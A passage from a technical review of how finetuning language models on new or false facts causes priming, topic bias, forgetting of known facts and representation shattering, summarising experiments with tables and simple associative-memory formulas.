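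Their other remedy changes the update instead of the text. After the 20 training steps, they calculate how much each weight has changed and cancel the largest 8% of the changes. In PaLM 2, the median priming score fell by 96%, while memorization stayed largely intact and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Priming fell by about 70% in Gemma and 50% in Llama. The team found this remedy by accident. They had expected the largest changes to matter most for learning the text, and when they kept only the top 15%, the model retained both the text and the priming.

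In 2024 they had recommended nearly the opposite. Every 500 steps, they kept only the largest 15% of the changes, which almost completely erased a fabricated fact and largely spared the finetuning task. The difference may come from how often the text appeared. In the 2024 experiment, the fabricated fact appeared at most once every 25 steps, so most of the largest changes probably came from the finetuning task. In 2025 the odd text was in every batch, so many of the largest changes probably came from it.

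The effect also depends on what share of the changes is cancelled. Cancelling the largest 4% of changes in PaLM 2 reduced priming only mildly. In the 2024 experiments, cancelling the largest 20% of the changes from a fabricated fact erased all recall of that fact. A developer who wants to keep the new fact but remove the priming may have to find the right percentage for each model.

### Traces of a whole topic

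Finetuning on many documents about one subject can leave a broader bias than priming scores measure, because those scores track only one word. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents, including wrong instructions for baking cakes. They recorded each model's internal activity on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, before and after finetuning, and averaged the difference. That difference was enough to identify the topic of the finetuning documents. When they amplified it in the model trained on the baking documents and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about baking cakes.

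The bias often does not show in answers to ordinary questions unless it is amplified, so it is not the same as a wrong answer. Minder and colleagues think it is a form of overfitting. Every training document is about cakes, so a model that always leans towards cakes predicts those documents better. To test this, they removed the bias from three small models. All three then predicted the training documents less well. Two predicted ordinary web text better, and the result for the third was unclear.

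Mixing unrelated text into the training set mostly removed the bias. Adding just 4,000 web texts to 40,000 synthetic documents reduced it substantially. In Llama 3.2 1B, the mixing also weakened the false fact that the training was meant to teach. The traces appeared in models ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

### True and false statements after training on falsehoods

Training on a falsehood might also affect how a model represents truth in general. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, tests this on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The author used synthetic document finetuning to teach each model one of three falsehoods: bad advice on baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, or the claim that the result of a calculation depends on where you do it.

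The author measured the effect with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. To build it, the author subtracted the model's average activity on false statements about the meanings of Spanish words from its average activity on true ones. The result is a direction that separates true statements from false ones. A new statement's position along it gives a score between 0 and 1, which the author treats as the model's probability that the statement is true. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe was 93.5% accurate on other kinds of statement.

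The main test used 40 simple statements, some true (the Great Wall of China is in China) and some false (Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*). The table gives the average score for the true statements minus the average for the false ones.

| Finetuning data | Gap, 3B model | Gap, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| False baking advice | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet | 0.79 | 0.73 |
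| Calculations that depend on location | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | not tested | 0.88 |
| Assistant conversations | not tested | 0.89 |
| Ordinary maths problems | not tested | 0.75 |

Each falsehood narrowed the gap between the scores of true and false statements, even when the author rebuilt the probe after training. This was almost entirely because true statements scored lower in the larger model and false statements scored higher in the smaller one.

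The author concludes that exposure to false facts specifically makes true and false harder to separate, but the maths control makes this doubtful. Training on ordinary maths problems narrowed the gap by 0.13, more than the false baking advice did (0.10) and nearly as much as the three falsehoods did on average (0.15). The falsehood about calculations, also a maths topic, narrowed it most. A change of subject matter or style could therefore explain part of the effect. Synthetic documents about a true fact would have been a better control, because they would differ from the false documents only in being true.

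Some other evidence suggests that falsehood itself does harm. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) examines a method that trains models to give false answers about things they are supposed to forget. The models then gave more wrong answers on unrelated tasks, which the paper attributes to practice in producing false information. But this does not show that falsehood was the cause, since the models of Kaplan and colleagues also lost known facts after learning about invented places, which contradicted nothing they had already learned.

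The forum study also measured how far each falsehood spread. For each one, the author wrote 20 "downstream" statements that would be more likely if it were true, 20 negations of these, and 20 unrelated controls. For the dwarf planet, one downstream statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025, and one control was that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. The table shows the average change in the probe's score.

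| Falsehood | Model | The falsehood itself | Downstream | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking advice | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Baking advice | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Calculations | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Calculations | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The smaller model's scores for related statements shifted more consistently, but its scores for the unrelated controls also moved. The larger model's scores for the controls were steadier, but its scores for related statements often barely changed either. For two of the falsehoods, the larger model's scores fell slightly for both the downstream statements and their negations, although a change of belief should move them in opposite directions. The dwarf planet claim is a weak test because the smaller model's probe already gave it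 a score of 0.94 before training.

Downstream statements' scores tended to rise most if they were low before training and to fall if they were high, so high confidence did not prevent change. Random error in the scores could also produce this pattern, but the unrelated controls did not show it.

It is also unclear how well these scores measure belief. Researchers report on Anthropic's alignment blog that standard truth probes wrongly classify facts implanted with synthetic documents as true. They then built stricter probes by including some implanted facts, labelled true or false, in the training examples. These probes classified only the most plausible of the remaining implanted facts as true. The large score increases for the falsehoods themselves may therefore overstate how far the models accepted them.

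The small changes in the table are even less certain. With 20 statements in a set, one statement moving from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the average by 0.04, as much as several of the reported changes. The drop in separation is larger and appeared in all six models trained on falsehoods, but it is also based on only 40 statements.

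## Does related knowledge suffer most, and why?

In the clearest experiment so far, a model forgot the most known facts when the new facts had similar subjects. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model up to a million invented places. When the invented places had names like those of real cities, the model forgot where many real places are. When they were named with random identifiers, it forgot very few. This result is hard to reconcile with two other explanations of factual forgetting, though there is evidence for both.

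### Three explanations and their predictions

One possible explanation is that training on answers the model hasn't learned teaches it to answer without knowing, so it relies less on what it has stored. Alternatively, the network may run out of capacity, so that each new fact displaces something already stored. A third possibility is interference, in which storing a new fact damages facts about similar subjects because the new and old facts share a representation.

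| Explanation | Known facts that should suffer | Should the names of the new subjects matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering without knowing | Any that a user asks about in the same way | No |
| Limited capacity | All kinds, and more of them as new facts accumulate | No |
| Interference | Mainly those whose subjects resemble the new ones | Yes |

All three could be true at once, so the useful question is how much of the loss each explains.

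### Answering without knowing

A model that can't work out the answers to some training questions can still reduce its training error by learning which answers such questions usually have. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this a "blind guess". They finetuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, varying only the answers to unfamiliar ones, meaning those the original model did badly on. In one training set, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to choosing B and C half the time each, whatever the right answer.

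The same happened with trivia questions. When the training answer to every unfamiliar question was "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers was assigned to training questions at random, familiarity made no difference. This is strong evidence that unfamiliar training examples teach a model how to respond when it lacks an answer. The experiment explains why a model guesses more readily, but it doesn't explain forgetting, because the models still got most familiar questions right.

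Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, come closer to explaining forgetting. They built two training sets with the same kinds of question and the same three answers (USA, soccer and actor). One set had questions about well-known subjects, such as which country Chrysler is from, and the other had questions about obscure ones. They tested Llama 7B on questions with other answers, so repeating a training answer was always wrong. The model scored 44.5% after training on well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones.

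They attribute this to a shortcut. If the model barely knows a person, the word "occupation" helps it predict "actor" much more than the name does. Training then makes the model attend less to the name and more to the type of question, and this carries over to every other question of that type. In a one-layer transformer, they prove that the model stops recalling a fact once attention to its subject falls below a threshold, and that the threshold is higher for facts the weights store less strongly. Llama's behaviour fits this explanation. It attended less to the subject after training on obscure facts. The two versions did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap widened as the test included less popular ones. The greater losses among MaybeKnown facts, described earlier, would also fit.

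*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes a related fault called "Frequency Shock", in which finetuned models answer with rare names too often if those names appeared in the training set, and with common names not often enough if they did not. Pletenev and colleagues' model that kept naming Alençon may be an extreme case.

However, a model can lose facts without any change in what it attends to. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small transformer on invented biographies and then finetuned it on new people. Its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, and fell further when there were more new people. Its attention patterns stayed very stable throughout. A toy network with no attention layers reproduced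 the main results. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with real questions, training only the feed-forward parts lowered accuracy on held-out known facts almost exactly as much as training all the weights. Forgetting therefore doesn't depend on the shortcut, though the shortcut may add to it in some cases.

### Running out of room

The best evidence for a capacity limit comes from Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained two copies of a model with 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens of text per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then finetuned both on Spanish, penalizing each copy for changing its predictions on text it had generated. The lightly trained copy improved in Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained copy could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. In further runs, larger models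 forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same level in pretraining.

A full model must therefore overwrite something. This matters for small commercial models, because developers train some of them on tens of thousands of tokens per parameter. Still, a lack of room can't explain most of the forgetting even in these experiments, because the same kind of penalty removed most of it without making the model larger. Marek and colleagues measured how well the models predicted whole bodies of text, so their results don't show which individual facts a full model loses.

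### Invented cities and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues designed their test to separate the three explanations. They used one model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and one question, "Which country is X located in?" They invented two kinds of place names. Some resembled city names, which they made by splitting real place names into tokens and recombining the pieces, so that Bergamo and Pasadena gave "Bergadena". They discarded any result that matched a real place name. The others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each invented place a real country at random and taught the model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 of these facts at a time.

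When the new facts used city-like names, accuracy on held-out known facts fell from its peak by several percentage points even in the smallest runs, and by 39 points with a million new facts. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every size. A difference in learning can't explain this gap, because in both conditions the model learned every new fact and still answered at least 90% of the known training questions correctly.

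Both kinds of name should have done similar damage if the model had simply learned to answer without knowing, since it knew nothing about either. The same is true if it had run out of room, since a million facts should take up about as much room under either naming scheme. A rough calculation also suggests that these facts need little room. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is at least 3 billion bits for this model. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million choices take fewer than 8 million bits, or less than 0.3% of that capacity. The facts would probably fit even if the network stored them very wastefully, so this test provides little evidence about a model that is already full.

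To see whether forgetting depends on how close the resemblance is, the team also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a city-like name with pieces of random identifier. Before any finetuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's last-layer representations of each kind of name and those of real cities. Then they taught the model 10,000 facts about names of each kind.

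| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises at every step. The training can't have created this pattern, because the measurement came first. The ordering by similarity was the same at every layer except the earliest. A simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether a name is a city gave the same ordering in the last few layers, but showed no clear trend in one of two smaller repeat runs.

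The new answers seemed to matter far less than the new names. In another set of runs with a million facts, the team replaced the real countries used as answers with invented country names or random labels. City-like place names caused a drop of 38 to 41 points whichever answers they were paired with, while random identifiers caused a drop of about 4.

The model's internal representations also show signs of the damage. In the runs with 10,000 facts, the team measured how far a middle layer's representations of real places the model already knew turned from their original direction (1 minus the cosine similarity). This drift rose to about 5% in the first epoch with either kind of name, probably because the model was learning the question format. It then stayed there with random identifiers but climbed to about 11% with city-like names. Self-distillation, which prevented most of the forgetting,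 also kept drift near 5% with city-like names. The similarities between pairs of known places changed too, so the representations did not simply move together. These results fit interference well, but they show only that drift and forgetting occur together.

### Stored facts as a sum of products

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of overlap by treating the model's factual memory as a single matrix. Each subject x has a key k, the vector that represents it inside the model. Each answer y has a vector u, which the output layer uses to score that answer. The memory adds up one product for every stored fact:

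W = sum over stored facts of (u_answer × k_subjectᵀ)

score of answer y for subject x = u_yᵀ W k_x

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a matrix. When W multiplies the key for Milan, each stored fact contributes its answer vector, scaled by the dot product of its own key with Milan's. If all keys had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, the result would be the vector for Italy alone. Real keys are not at right angles, so the result also includes a little of every similar subject's answer.

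Finetuning on a new fact changes the same matrix. For each possible answer, a gradient step pushes the score up or down by the target (1 for the right answer, 0 for any other) minus the model's current probability. Adding up those pushes gives

change in W = η (u_new − ū) k_newᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model now gives them. The change is again a single product of two vectors, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. As the model learns the fact, ū approaches u_new and the change shrinks towards zero. This would explain why accuracy on known facts levels off once the model has finished learning the new ones.

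To find the effect on an old fact, multiply the change by the old subject's key:

change in score of y for the old subject = η [u_y · (u_new − ū)] × [k_new · k_old]

The first bracket depends on the answers, and the second depends on how much the two keys overlap. The earlier calculation about the WMO and the WHO has the same form.

A toy example with made-up numbers shows how overlap between keys can determine whether the model's answer changes. Suppose Italy's score for Milan is 1.0 higher than Greece's. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 1.5 for any subject with the same key as Bergadena. If Milan's key has an overlap of 0.8 with Bergadena's, Greece's relative score for Milan rises by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. This is more than Italy's lead, so the model now places Milan in Greece. If the new place is instead Loc_fcfb46ee and its key has an overlap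 of 0.1 with Milan's, the rise is only 0.15 and the answer stays Italy. The answer changes once the overlap exceeds about 0.67.

With many new facts, pushes towards different countries partly cancel, so the total effect grows more slowly than the number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the chance of forgetting an old fact rises with

η √(S / d) ÷ m, where S = number of new facts × their average squared overlap with the old one

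Here d is the number of dimensions in a key and m is the old answer's lead over its closest rival. The formula fits several results. Teaching more facts does more harm, but the harm grows much more slowly if overlap is small. MaybeKnown facts are also easier to lose than HighlyKnown ones, presumably because their leads are smaller.

The account predicts which facts will suffer more than others, but not by how much. Its derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed, whereas the drift measurements show that they move. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, although the experiment reused the same countries many times.

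If the numbers in the table are taken at face value, even the predicted orderings fail. With a million random identifiers at an average overlap of 0.45, S is at least 200,000. With 10,000 city-like names, S can't exceed 10,000, because no overlap is greater than 1. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a loss of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. One possible reason is that all the keys share a component, which raises every similarity without causing this kind of forgetting. Another is that the model looks facts up in earlier layers, where the overlaps may differ.

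### Representation shattering in edited models

A similar formula applies when developers edit a fact directly. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived it for a family of editing methods that includes the one by Meng and colleagues. After a series of edits, the disturbance to an old fact is

sum over edits of (overlap of the edited key with the old key) × (new value − current value)

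A value here is the vector that a feed-forward layer returns for a key. The formula measures overlap after rescaling the keys so that directions common to many of them count for less, which would remove at least some of the common component just mentioned. That rescaling comes from the editing methods, so it may not apply to ordinary finetuning. If the rescaled keys were all at right angles, editing one fact would not affect the others. Hu and colleagues found that most overlaps were close to zero but some were large, in every layer of every model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. The keys were closer to right angles in larger models, so edits to those models should interfere less with other facts.

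The damage can extend to the arrangement of a whole set of related facts. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 made-up entities arranged in three separate circular orders. The training text gave each entity's neighbours in each order, up to four places away in either direction. The model's internal representations also formed rings, and the model could infer neighbour relations that the training text never stated.

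They then used the editing method of Meng and colleagues to change single facts. Even edits that corrected one of the model's mistakes lowered its overall accuracy by about 22 points on average. When an edit replaced a true fact with a false one, the damage depended on how far the new answer was from the old one along the ring. Accuracy on the facts the method was supposed to preserve fell by about 2 points when the two answers were one place apart, 67 points when they were two places apart and 75 points when they were three or four places apart.

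Nishi and colleagues measured the distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after each edit:

R = size of the change in the table of distances ÷ size of the original table

The size of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Across the corrective edits, R accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905). In models with a high R, the ring was no longer recognisable. The researchers call this representation shattering. They don't claim to have formally proved that the distortion causes the loss, but changing the edit distance changed both the distortion and the loss, which is better evidence than a correlation alone.

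The team also edited Llama 3 8B with false facts about the months, such as "August is eight months after January." After 36 edits, the further the false answers were from the true ones, the more distorted the ring formed by the model's representations of the months was, and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. The decline was gradual, so the collapse in the two-layer model doesn't show how large the effect is in real models.

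Distance mattered a great deal here, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that the choice of answer made little difference. The formula from Hu and colleagues may explain why. An edit has to replace an answer the model already holds, and a more distant replacement differs more from the current value, but the model has no stored answer to replace for an invented place.

### Where overlap falls short

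The test with invented places uses a single relation, but other experiments show that the question matters as well as the subject. When Dang and colleagues taught a model the universities of unknown people, its memory of known people's universities got much worse, but its memory of their birth years hardly changed. Overlap between names alone should have damaged both. The damage therefore probably depends on the combination of the subject and what the question asks about it. A shared question is not enough either, because the random identifiers appeared in exactly the same question as the real places and did little harm.

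The experiment also can't separate the effect of a name's form from that of its meaning. "Bergadena" shares tokens with real names and also looks like the name of a city, so either could cause the overlap. The random identifiers all begin with "Loc_", so the model can easily tell the new facts from the old and treat them differently. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a version of the first explanation in which the model learns to guess only about names that look like those in the new facts. A useful follow-up would give the new places names that share no tokens with real ones, but describe the places as cities in the text. It would also help to know whether the losses are largest for the real places most similar to each new one, since the reported losses are averages over all the real places.

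Studies of broader training have not found that overlap predicts forgetting. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, finetuned the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B on 85 tasks, one at a time, and recorded how much worse it became at predicting each of about 140,000 pretraining documents. They compared this with four measures of similarity between the task and the document, based on wording, the model's internal representations and gradients. None of the measures had a correlation with forgetting stronger than 0.1 in either direction. The model forgot some documents more than others whichever task it learned, and this pattern alone explained more than half of the variation in forgetting.

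These results don't directly contradict those on invented places. A document of up to 2,048 tokens contains many facts, and its average similarity to a whole task could hide strong overlap between a few of those facts and the task. Some documents may also be easier to forget because the model's top predictions in them are only slightly more probable than the alternatives, which the associative-memory account allows for. But the study suggests that a developer can't yet predict what a model will forget just by comparing new training data with old text.

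The answers may matter more than the runs with different countries suggest. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built a similar associative memory in which all the keys share a component. Recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily when the new answers came from the same range as all the old ones. When the new answers came from only part of that range, recall of old facts with answers outside that part collapsed and later partly recovered, because a shift shared by all the old facts had temporarily hidden them. Such a shift can also affect facts about different subjects, so similarity between individual subjects can't explain every loss.

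Overlap does not explain priming well either, because the formula above does not produce the probability threshold that Sun and colleagues found. Forgetting also seems to depend less than priming does on how surprising the new facts are. Training on random labels in place of countries raised the loss on known facts by only about 3 points, even though those labels must have been very improbable answers before training.

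Overlap is not always harmful. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares the gradient for an edited fact with the gradients for related facts that ought to change with it. The more similar the gradients were, the more often the related facts changed correctly. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the similarity that lets learning about Bergadena disturb what a model knows about Milan may also help a model update the facts that follow from a new one.

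## Is the old fact erased or only harder to reach?

Much of what a model seems to forget during finetuning is still in its weights, at least at first. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the fact is still there, because a model normally gives only its top-scoring answer. Suppose that before finetuning, a model gives Bern a probability of 0.60 as the home of the Universal Postal Union and Vienna 0.10. If finetuning changes these to 0.30 and 0.35, the model will answer Vienna, although Bern is still far more probable than any city except Vienna. If Bern's probability drops to the level of Oslo's or Lima's, the fact has probably gone. Both cases count as factual forgetting, but the first is much easier to repair.

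### Tests that can find a hidden fact

| Test | Sign that the fact is still there | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question, or let the model reason first | It gives the right answer | It may have guessed, or worked the answer out from other facts |
| Retrain the model briefly on other old facts | Accuracy returns on facts left out of the retraining | The retraining set may give away some of the answers |
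| Compare log-probabilities | The old answer scores above equally plausible ones | It may be a common answer to all such questions |
| Propose the answer and ask whether it is right | The model accepts it and rejects wrong ones | The model may tend to say yes |

A model that fails all four tests may still hold the fact in a form they miss. The tests can also find traces too weak to be useful. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that facts a model got wrong after twenty later updates were still detectable in its log-probabilities.

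Calderon and colleagues measured how much reasoning improves fact recall in models built to reason. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they had not encoded, so guessing explains little of the gain. The team did not finetune the models, so these figures may not apply to facts that a model loses during finetuning.

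### Accuracy that returns after retraining

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a loss of performance without a loss of knowledge. By its definition, forgetting is spurious when training on new material makes the model much worse at an old task, but further training on examples that share no facts with that task restores its performance.

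Researchers trained a model on short biographies of 100,000 invented people and on questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

To find out whether the old facts had survived, the team took copies of the model from different points in training. They retrained each copy on half of the old questions, in a single pass, and tested it on the other half. The two halves shared no facts, so retraining could not have taught the model the test answers. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies from the first 150 steps. In copies from the end of training, it rose from at most about 20% to 96%, so very little of the loss was permanent.

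Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to lost "task alignment", meaning the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier training on old questions, which suggests they were undoing that training. Later steps changed the weights in a different space, especially in the lowest layers. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. But the old and new questions had the same form, so it is unclear what ability the model lost.

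### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on a case where old facts came back without any retraining. They trained an eight-layer transformer on biographies of 4,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as employer and birthplace. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. Half the people, group A, had answers from one half, and the rest, group B, had answers from the other. Once the model could recall all the biographies, they finetuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

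Recall of group A fell to 12% within about 50 steps, when the model had learned fewer than half of the new facts. Recall of group B barely changed during this initial drop. Recall of group A then partly recovered and later declined slowly, although group A never appeared in the finetuning data. This transformer had only attention layers. In a version that also had feed-forward layers, recall of group A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%.

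At the lowest point, the model recalled only 12% of group A's facts. But the log-probability test shows that for 86% of the facts, it still ranked the right answer above all others in group A's half. Answers from the other half had moved ahead of the correct ones, but the model had not confused the people in group A with one another.

### How a shared shift hides old facts

To explain this, Palit and colleagues use the small associative memory mentioned in the previous section. Each subject in it has the key

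key = √α × (part shared by all subjects) + √(1 − α) × (part unique to this subject)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. Real keys share a part because, for example, all questions about employers have similar wording. The unique parts are nearly at right angles to one another, so any two keys overlap by about α. According to the key-overlap account in the previous section, every training step on a new fact therefore also moves the representations of all the old facts.

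These movements would largely cancel if the new facts pushed in different directions. Here, all the new answers are in the same half, so every new fact pushes towards that half. To a first approximation,

rate of change of each old representation = −α × (average error gradient of the new facts)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old representations shift together. This raises the scores of cities in group B's half for everyone. Suppose someone in group A was born in Boston, and the model scores Boston 5, Denver 2, and every city in group B's half 1. If the shift adds 5 to each city in group B's half, those cities all score 6 and the model answers wrongly. Boston still leads Denver by 3, and removing the shift makes Boston the top answer again.

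The recovery comes from normalization, a standard part of a transformer that rescales each representation to a fixed length. As the shared shift grows, it leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one subject from another. Early in training this helps the model with the new facts, because the distinguishing part still points to wrong answers for them. Once that part points to the right answers, the shift gets in the way, and training reduces it. In the small model,

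the shift grows while σ × M_shared > s × M_own, and shrinks when the inequality reverses

Here s is the size of the shift and σ is the size of the distinguishing part. M_shared measures how strongly the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the model's current guesses, and M_own measures the same for the distinguishing part. M_own starts out negative, so the shift grows. M_shared falls to nearly zero once the model's guesses are in the correct half. When M_own becomes positive, the shift starts to shrink. Without normalization, the old facts never came back in the small model.

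Recovery is incomplete because the force that reduces the shift weakens as the model learns the new facts, and because the output layer keeps some of the bias. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact build up without being reversed, which causes the slow decline at the end. When the small model got a group A fact wrong, it gave the answer to the most similar new fact twice as often as the answer to a random one, as expected from interference.

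### Removing the shift

If the shared shift causes the collapse, removing it should bring the old facts back. For each attribute, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the answer scores across group A. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%. This is strong evidence that the shared shift causes the collapse, but calculating the average requires a list of the old facts.

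They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with a billion parameters, on 422 real facts. It recalled 87% of them before finetuning. The new facts were about invented people, with employers and cities assigned at random, or real products whose makers the model did not know. This time the team removed the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix, a method that doesn't require a list of old facts.

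| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts, direction removed | New facts recalled | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing the strongest direction restored many old facts, but the model also lost many new ones, so the edit is more useful as a test than as a repair. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The edit did more than undo some of the training. In the product runs, the edited model recalled 34% of the new facts and 88% of the old ones. When the unedited model had learned the same share of new facts, it recalled 73% of the old ones.

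Preventing the shift does not prevent the lasting loss. When the team blocked the shift at every training step in the small model, recall of the old facts did not collapse, but after 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% without the block.

### When the loss lasts

When the new people's answers came from both halves, the transformer with feed-forward layers lost recall of the old facts only gradually, and it still recalled 94% of them after 1,000 steps. So lasting loss can be much smaller than temporary loss, at least for a while.

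In OLMo, recall of old facts partly recovered during training on invented people but kept declining during training on products. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's name gives a clue to its maker, as a car model does to a carmaker, so the shared direction keeps helping with the new facts and training never removes it. In the table, removing one direction raised recall from 55% to 79%, which suggests that much of the knowledge that seemed lost was still in the model but hidden. The two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the team tested only one pretrained model.

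A push towards one half of the answers can't explain the collapse in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, because the old and new people's answers came from the same pools. Kaplan and colleagues also used real countries as answers for both their old and new places, so on this account their model's losses should be mostly gradual and lasting, but accuracy alone can't confirm that.

The amount of forgetting researchers find also depends on when they test the model. Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, and recall of old facts was lowest anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but always when the model had learned 36–44% of the new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, the low point came later in learning, at 89%, and the drop was smaller. Higher learning rates made the drop larger. Early stopping prevented most of the damage in the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues,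 but it could make forgetting worse if training ends near the low point. After 80 steps on invented people, OLMo had lost most of the old facts and learned almost none of the new ones.

### Recognising a fact without producing it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested recognition separately from recall. They taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training text stated each fact in ten ways and contained no questions. The researchers asked each model to produce the answer, to accept a correct answer and to reject a wrong one. They asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model could not do well just by agreeing.

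All the models learned to judge answers before they could produce them, and at some points they judged well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. When the team continued training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models. Judgments that stay above chance show that some of the memory survived, but a smaller drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that more of it survived, because judging is easier and guessing gets half the judgments right.

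The team then replaced the answer to each fact in the training text and trained the models again. The models now gave the new answer, but still accepted the old one as correct when asked about it. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. In the earlier example, a model would answer that the World Meteorological Organization is in Nairobi, then also accept that it is in Geneva. The training text didn't include a statement that the old answer had become wrong, and real news often leaves this out too.

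Davidson and colleagues could not control what commercial models had learned, so they compared facts with more and less coverage on the web. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. On average, GPT 5.4 produced the right answer 45% of the time and judged proposed answers correctly 73% of the time. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 65% and 83%. Both abilities were generally better for recent events and well-covered topics, just as both had improved in the open models with more training.

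One test for the multi-verse state used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. The models had to judge claims that a song held a certain rank in a certain week, when it had actually held that rank in a nearby week. For both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of rejecting these claims were about 40% lower than the odds of rejecting claims about a random top-ten song. The effect was strongest for songs from one week before or after. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because a model could confuse similar dates. Gemini 3 Flash accepted songs from later weeks about as readily as songs from earlier ones, which fits confusion at least as well as a failure to discard old facts.

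### What a hidden fact is worth to a user

A user who asks once gets the same wrong answer whether the model has lost the fact or only lost access to it. The reply doesn't show whether the model still stores the right answer, so the user has no particular reason to ask again.

Asking again may help, depending on how the question is asked. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between two phrasings of the same question in any of their 13 models. Rewording might help more after finetuning, since Dang and colleagues found much less damage on questions worded differently from the training questions. Letting the model reason is more promising, but the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested still failed to recall 11–12% of the facts. Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort from low to medium did not make models better at producing answers.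 This may be because their models already reasoned at the low setting and a basketball score offers few related facts to reason from.

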